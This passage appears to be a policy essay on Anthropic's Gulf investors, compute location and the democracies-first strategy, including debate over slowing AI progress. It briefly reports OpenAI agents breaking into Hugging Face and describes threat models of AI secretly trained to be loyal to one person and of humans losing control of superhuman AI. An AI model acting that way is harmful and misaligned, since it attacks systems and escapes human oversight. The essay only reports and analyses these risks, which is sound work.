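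"Hold firm if they ask" is therefore mostly a prediction about how a handful of people will behave, which is why the forum argument about Gulf money soon turned to whether Anthropic's leaders keep their word.

The November 2025 critique lists the Gulf fundraising among many complaints. It also accuses the leadership of giving early backers the impression that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, then pushing it, and of quietly removing commitments from its safety policy. Its best argument is that Anthropic's changes of mind have consistently made it more like an ordinary AI company, whereas people who are honestly learning change their minds in various directions. Taking Gulf money after refusing Saudi money fits that pattern. One supporter of the critique added that the community had trusted OpenAI, then Anthropic, and had been fooled both times.

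Others on LessWrong found the critique unfair, although most of them were responding to the whole list and not to the Gulf money in particular. One commenter advised reading it as a collection of links and ignoring the narrative. He argued that the leaders of AI companies sometimes have to change their minds, and that a good critic would name the standard Anthropic should have met and compare it with other companies. Another thought a plot to deceive the staff was very implausible in a company full of people who had left OpenAI in protest. He thought it more likely that leaders mean well but come to believe what is convenient for them, without anyone at the company quite noticing.

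The milder diagnosis is more plausible, but it isn't much comfort. The erosion Amodei warned about can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, as long as each new deal looks like a small step from the last. He described this danger to his own staff in a message he presumably didn't expect to see in a magazine, which is some evidence that he takes it seriously. But outsiders can't tell from it what he would do if a fund offered $20 billion with one awkward condition.

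### Who gets richer

The Intercept covered the subject in June 2026, a few days after the $65 billion round. It noted that Anthropic's newly published policy paper, which argued that democracies must lead in AI, never mentioned the company's Emirati shareholder. Anthropic declined to comment.

The article is most useful for its details about that shareholder. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also runs the country's intelligence services. In 2020 Bill Marczak of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, placed him at the center of operations to hack and spy on people. Marczak also linked him, through G42, to ToTok, a messaging app that the New York Times had exposed as a tool of government surveillance. An engineer who worked at G42 at the time told WIRED that AI analyzed all the app's messages and calls for anything the government considered suspicious. This closely resembles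 the use of AI that Amodei fears most from autocrats.

If a Gulf fund had invested $1 billion in Anthropic in September 2025, its stake would have been worth perhaps $4 billion to $5 billion after dilution by the following May, because the company's valuation had risen more than fivefold. A gain of that size is less than 1% of what Qatar's fund already manages, so it wouldn't noticeably change what the state can afford to build. Chips are also harder for a Gulf government to get than money. The small percentage won't matter to anyone who thinks it wrong to do business with Gulf rulers at all, and Amodei's only reply to them in the memo is that the principle is hard to run a business on.

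The Intercept thought the stake was probably small and its influence limited, and mainly accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Matthew Tokson, a University of Utah law professor who agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China, told the site that the Emirati stake made the company's case against authoritarianism look more like "a cynical policy position" than a sincere one. That inference is weak, because a sincere company under competitive pressure could have taken the same money, and what Amodei told his staff in private about chips and autocrats matches what he says in public. The complaint about candor is stronger, because a company that asks governments to keep AI out of authoritarian hands could reasonably be expected to mention that an authoritarian government owns part of it.

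### When the ban has failed

A person can consistently want a rule for everyone and decline to follow it alone. People who favor higher taxes, for example, don't usually send the treasury extra money. Amodei's version of this argument works if the harm would happen anyway and holding back alone would achieve very little. Gulf investment comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. MGX had already backed OpenAI and xAI before it invested in Anthropic, and if Anthropic had refused, MGX would only have had more money for them or for something else.

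The same reasoning would permit too much. Anthropic opposed giant training clusters in the Gulf, the policy failed, and a rival is building there. If these facts justify taking the money, they would also seem to justify renting a gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi, and then whatever the least careful competitor does next. In the memo, only the distinction between money and the supply chain rules out these further steps.

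Amodei's distinction between taking Gulf money and building data centers in the Gulf is sound, and the collective-action argument is weaker for data centers. Refusing a Gulf fund's investment leaves the fund about as rich as before, but refusing to build a second large cluster in the Gulf may leave the government with one fewer site to seize and one fewer copy of a frontier model within its reach. Anthropic would therefore achieve something by holding back alone, even if a rival had already built there. But Amodei drew this line in a private message that leaked, and the company can abandon it more easily than a published commitment. Anthropic could make the line firmer by publicly committing to keep its training and newest models out of authoritarian countries, and by disclosing how much of the company their governments own.

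## Should democracies hold the compute first?

Amodei's distinction between Gulf money and Gulf data centers is part of a larger policy, the democracies-first strategy. Its supporters want democratic countries to keep frontier compute and the lead in AI. Their first argument is about military power. Amodei imagines one country's military controlling AI that outthinks any human expert while other countries have nothing like it, and he expects the result to resemble a war between humans and mice. He isn't sure nuclear weapons would deter that country, since its AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches.

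A lead in AI could also grow over time, because each generation of AI helps build the next. An autocracy that got ahead might therefore stay ahead, and if AI did the work of its police and informers, its people would find it very hard to overthrow. So democracies should take the lead first, and chips are the input they can most easily keep from others.

Amodei points out that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could defeat the others, each could still use it to repress its own population. The fear of repression therefore applies directly to the Gulf monarchies, even though hardly anyone expects the UAE to lead the world in AI. The fear of conquest is mostly about China, and it counts against Gulf data centers only if they help China or leave democracies with fewer chips.

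### From Aschenbrenner to the compute coalition

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that democracies should hold the compute first. He expected superintelligence by the end of the decade and compared its military effect to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology crushed a large army. He wanted the biggest clusters built in the United States or close democratic allies, because a dictatorship that hosted them could steal the weights or seize the site once the race became intense. He also thought a lead of a year or two would be much safer than a lead of a month or two, because the leader could use some of that time to work on safety.

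Amodei named the strategy the entente in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build quickly and keep the best chips from its adversaries. It would use its lead for military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually even its rivals would be better off accepting the offer than competing. By this standard, the May 2025 deals secured too little in return. The UAE promised investment and distance from Chinese AI, but nothing about how it governs itself.

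Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind because of smuggled chips, remote access and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

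Anthropic would close these loopholes, but it also wants Washington to promote exports of American AI so that Chinese companies don't get established abroad first. Defenders of Stargate UAE could cite that recommendation. The democracies-first strategy therefore leaves open whether a Gulf site run by American companies should count as losing compute to an authoritarian state or as expanding American AI abroad.

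### What makes companies build in the Gulf

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy want democracies to form a loose coalition that builds AI infrastructure together, and they tried to find out what draws companies elsewhere. They modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center over twelve years of operation in each of ten countries. In the United States, the data center would be worth about $10 billion. Each year of delay would cost about $550 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of the electricity price and $338 million for the loss of the usual state tax breaks.

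They estimate that a large project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first of the ten, 3.5% ahead of the United States. Its speed explains only part of this lead, since even a three-month delay reduces an American site's value by less than 2%. Lower costs or taxes presumably explain the rest. The United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if its projects took a year longer, and would rise to first if they took nine months less.

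These estimates leave out the Iran war, which could easily erase the UAE's advantage:

| Scenario | Delay in the UAE | Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | UAE compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% ahead |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% behind |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% behind |

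Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the war estimates highly uncertain. Still, the differences are small enough that democracies could keep most new data centers by approving them faster, without banning anyone from building in the Gulf. The Gulf also couldn't power all of them. Its countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States, and AI data centers may need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030. The Carnegie researchers recommend working with the Gulf states but not relying on them, because of their ties to China, their interest in surveillance and the danger of war.

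### How much a lead is worth

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that having the best model makes a country dominant. The United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories. Somebody still has to mine the minerals for a drone, build it and get it to the battlefield. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems couldn't detect or recover from. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could tempt Beijing to attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI before the lead became permanent.

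Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's paper in the ChinAI article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has found that electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so far more through communications, transport and logistics than through spectacular weapons. He notes that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, so a China with equally good models wouldn't necessarily put them to better use. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, chip controls also have more time to backfire by pushing China to build its own supply chain.

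One reader replied that Ding barely considers the chance that AI will improve enormously in a short time. That gap looks more serious now than it did in May 2026. By September, Amodei had written that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Ding's historical evidence is still a good reason to doubt that a better model would quickly win a conventional war, because armies have to buy new equipment and learn to use it. The evidence is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because they don't require factories to build new weapons.

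A lead in models is also easy to lose. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights or copy the methods overnight. He thinks the real advantage is in compute, where he estimates the United States leads by about nine to one. Data centers, unlike model weights, can't be downloaded, which is the best reason for the democracies-first strategy to concentrate on chips.

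### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, criticized the entente on LessWrong soon after Amodei proposed it. He argued that it would fail even if judged only by American national security. The plan requires the coalition to build and control AI far more capable than people, and nobody knows how to control such AI. Regulators expect the makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors to quantify the risk of disaster before they operate, but AI developers have no comparable estimates for superintelligence, and a race leaves less time to produce them. He concluded that the country that won the race would lose control of its own AI, whatever its form of government.

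Tegmark wanted the United States and China each to act in its own interest by banning AI it couldn't control and continuing to develop AI it could. Both would then have a reason to stop everyone else from building AI that can't be controlled. Many of his readers would agree only if they thought China would hold back. But on his view, a giant cluster in Abu Dhabi is dangerous for much the same reason as one in Texas.

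People who agree about autocracy can still disagree about the entente because they differ on how likely humans are to keep control of AI at all. The risk of lasting authoritarian rule by humans is the chance that humans keep control multiplied by the chance that authoritarians then prevail. Suppose authoritarians would prevail half the time:

- If humans have a 90% chance of keeping control, the risk of authoritarian rule is 45% and the risk of losing control is 10%.
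- If they have a 20% chance, the risk of authoritarian rule is 10% and the risk of losing control is 80%.

People who believe the higher figure will probably want democracies ahead, while those who believe the lower one will want everybody to slow down. The figures are only illustrative and leave out the effect of the race itself.

Anthropic thinks a big lead would make the race safer. It argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Ding isn't convinced, and cites a theoretical model of AI races in which extra competitors make the race more dangerous under some conditions and safer under others. Anthropic's point about pressure seems right when rivals are only months apart, but a country has to race to gain a lead, and its rival may respond by racing too.

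### Whether Gulf compute speeds up the race

More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, so a new data center could leave less time for safety work even if it is in a democracy and an American company owns all its chips.

Parrack's figures give a rough sense of how much less. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. These figures are consistent with research speed growing with the square root of compute. On that assumption, if Gulf sites added 10% to developers' research compute, research would go about 5% faster, and two years of progress would take about 23 months. If they doubled it, the same progress would take 17 months. The effect would be smaller if some of the chips served customers instead.

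Gulf sites might also add nothing to the world's total compute. If Mowshowitz is right that the supply of top chips is roughly fixed, the chips in Abu Dhabi would otherwise have run somewhere else. If the real shortage is electricity or money, Gulf sites would run chips that would otherwise sit idle. That would please people who want American companies to have more compute, but not those who want more time before advanced AI arrives. Critics who say the deals take chips away from American companies can't also say that those same chips add compute to the race.

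Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want to shift the balance toward democracies without speeding up the overall buildout. But their main remedy, faster approval of data centers in democracies, would speed it up wherever slow approvals are holding it back.

### Whether democracies are safe holders

In practice, keeping compute in democracies has mostly meant keeping it in the United States, with a handful of American companies. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States, and Google alone holds about a quarter of global AI computing power, according to the Carnegie researchers' figures. The European Union has less than 5%.

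In January 2026 Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, non-democratic countries with large data centers third, and AI companies like his own fourth. So Amodei, who had proposed the entente, was more worried about the United States than about the UAE. He reasoned that democracies rely on soldiers and officials who would refuse to turn on their own people, but AI tools need very few people to operate them. He added that some democracies' safeguards were already eroding.

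The ranking means that putting chips in democracies solves only part of the problem. It doesn't justify moving chips from Texas to Abu Dhabi, because the UAE ranks lower largely because it has no company that builds frontier models, and it would presumably move up if it got one.

Amodei wanted firm limits on what democracies do with AI. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, and he wanted great caution about fully autonomous weapons, because a few people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He thought existing law left gaps. For instance, the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could then work out what each citizen thinks of the government.

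Within weeks Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over similar limits. The Pentagon, a customer, wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, and Anthropic sued.

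The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected governments, not company executives, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Amodei's critics make a related point about safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants people to take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Yet in the same dispute, the government punished Anthropic, a supplier that had ruled out mass surveillance. Anthropic could at least refuse in public and go to court, which G42 could hardly do in Abu Dhabi, where the national security adviser is its chairman.

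The deeper danger is power concentration, in which a small group gains hard-to-reverse control over others. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how this could happen even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to that person, and the army might then adopt those models. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. Export controls don't prevent any of this, but independent audits, models that refuse to help with a coup and wider access to the best AI might.

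### Exclusion, conditions and safety institutions

Aschenbrenner argued for excluding the Gulf states from frontier compute. Exclusion is the surest way to stop a Gulf government from seizing a frontier data center, but it would now mean taking back access that the UAE already has. It would also give up any chance of shaping how Emirati companies use AI.

Hosting under strict conditions keeps that chance. American operators and good monitoring could address many of the risks, but they wouldn't remove the host's leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host compute to members of OPEC, the oil cartel, and think a host with even a single-digit percentage of world supply could hurt others if it could credibly take that supply offline. So the conditions would have to include a limit on the Gulf's total share. Gulf governments could put the rest of their money into data centers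 in democracies. France and the UAE are already planning a joint venture worth more than $30 billion, with backing from MGX.

Another option is to help Gulf states build safety institutions, such as a technical institute that tests models and reports incidents. This could reduce accidents, which the rulers also have reason to fear. It would do much less to prevent deliberate repression, because the institute would answer to the same government that might carry it out, in a country without independent courts or a free press. Foreign inspectors with a right to publish their findings would be a better check. They could work like the "embedded evaluators" that Amodei now wants inside AI companies, who are outsiders with the same kind of access as employees.

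### Slowing down without losing the lead

Those evaluators are the first part of the plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he wants AI companies in democracies to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. This brings him closer to Tegmark, though he still wants democracies to stay ahead.

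In a passage that Bauschard reports, he would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", which is too short for a slowdown of a year or two. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to secure through tighter chip controls would be long enough. On this plan, democracies would gain time to work on safety by keeping chips from China.

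Parrack thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow down sooner. An American developer with 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute could match the rival's research with under a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. His argument depends on the compute advantage lasting, and therefore on export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America's advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions, and supports three bills Amodei backs to slow China by other means. But he thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", and he doesn't like the company racing to superintelligence to set an example.

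In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legal speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without restraint, and he wants Washington to negotiate with China while keeping its chip controls firmly in place. Ding had warned in ChinAI that tighter controls would undermine cooperation on safety, especially if an agreement relied on chips that can verify how their owners use them. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents despite the controls, but a binding limit on AI progress would require far more trust.

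The Gulf states should be easier to bring into a slowdown than China because they depend on American chips. The US government could require G42 to accept the same limits on the pace of AI development, and the same evaluators, as American developers before it received more chips. The government gave up much of that leverage in July 2026, when it let G42 import chips without a license. If American developers slow down and G42 faces no such limits, its data centers will become more attractive to anyone who doesn't want to slow down.
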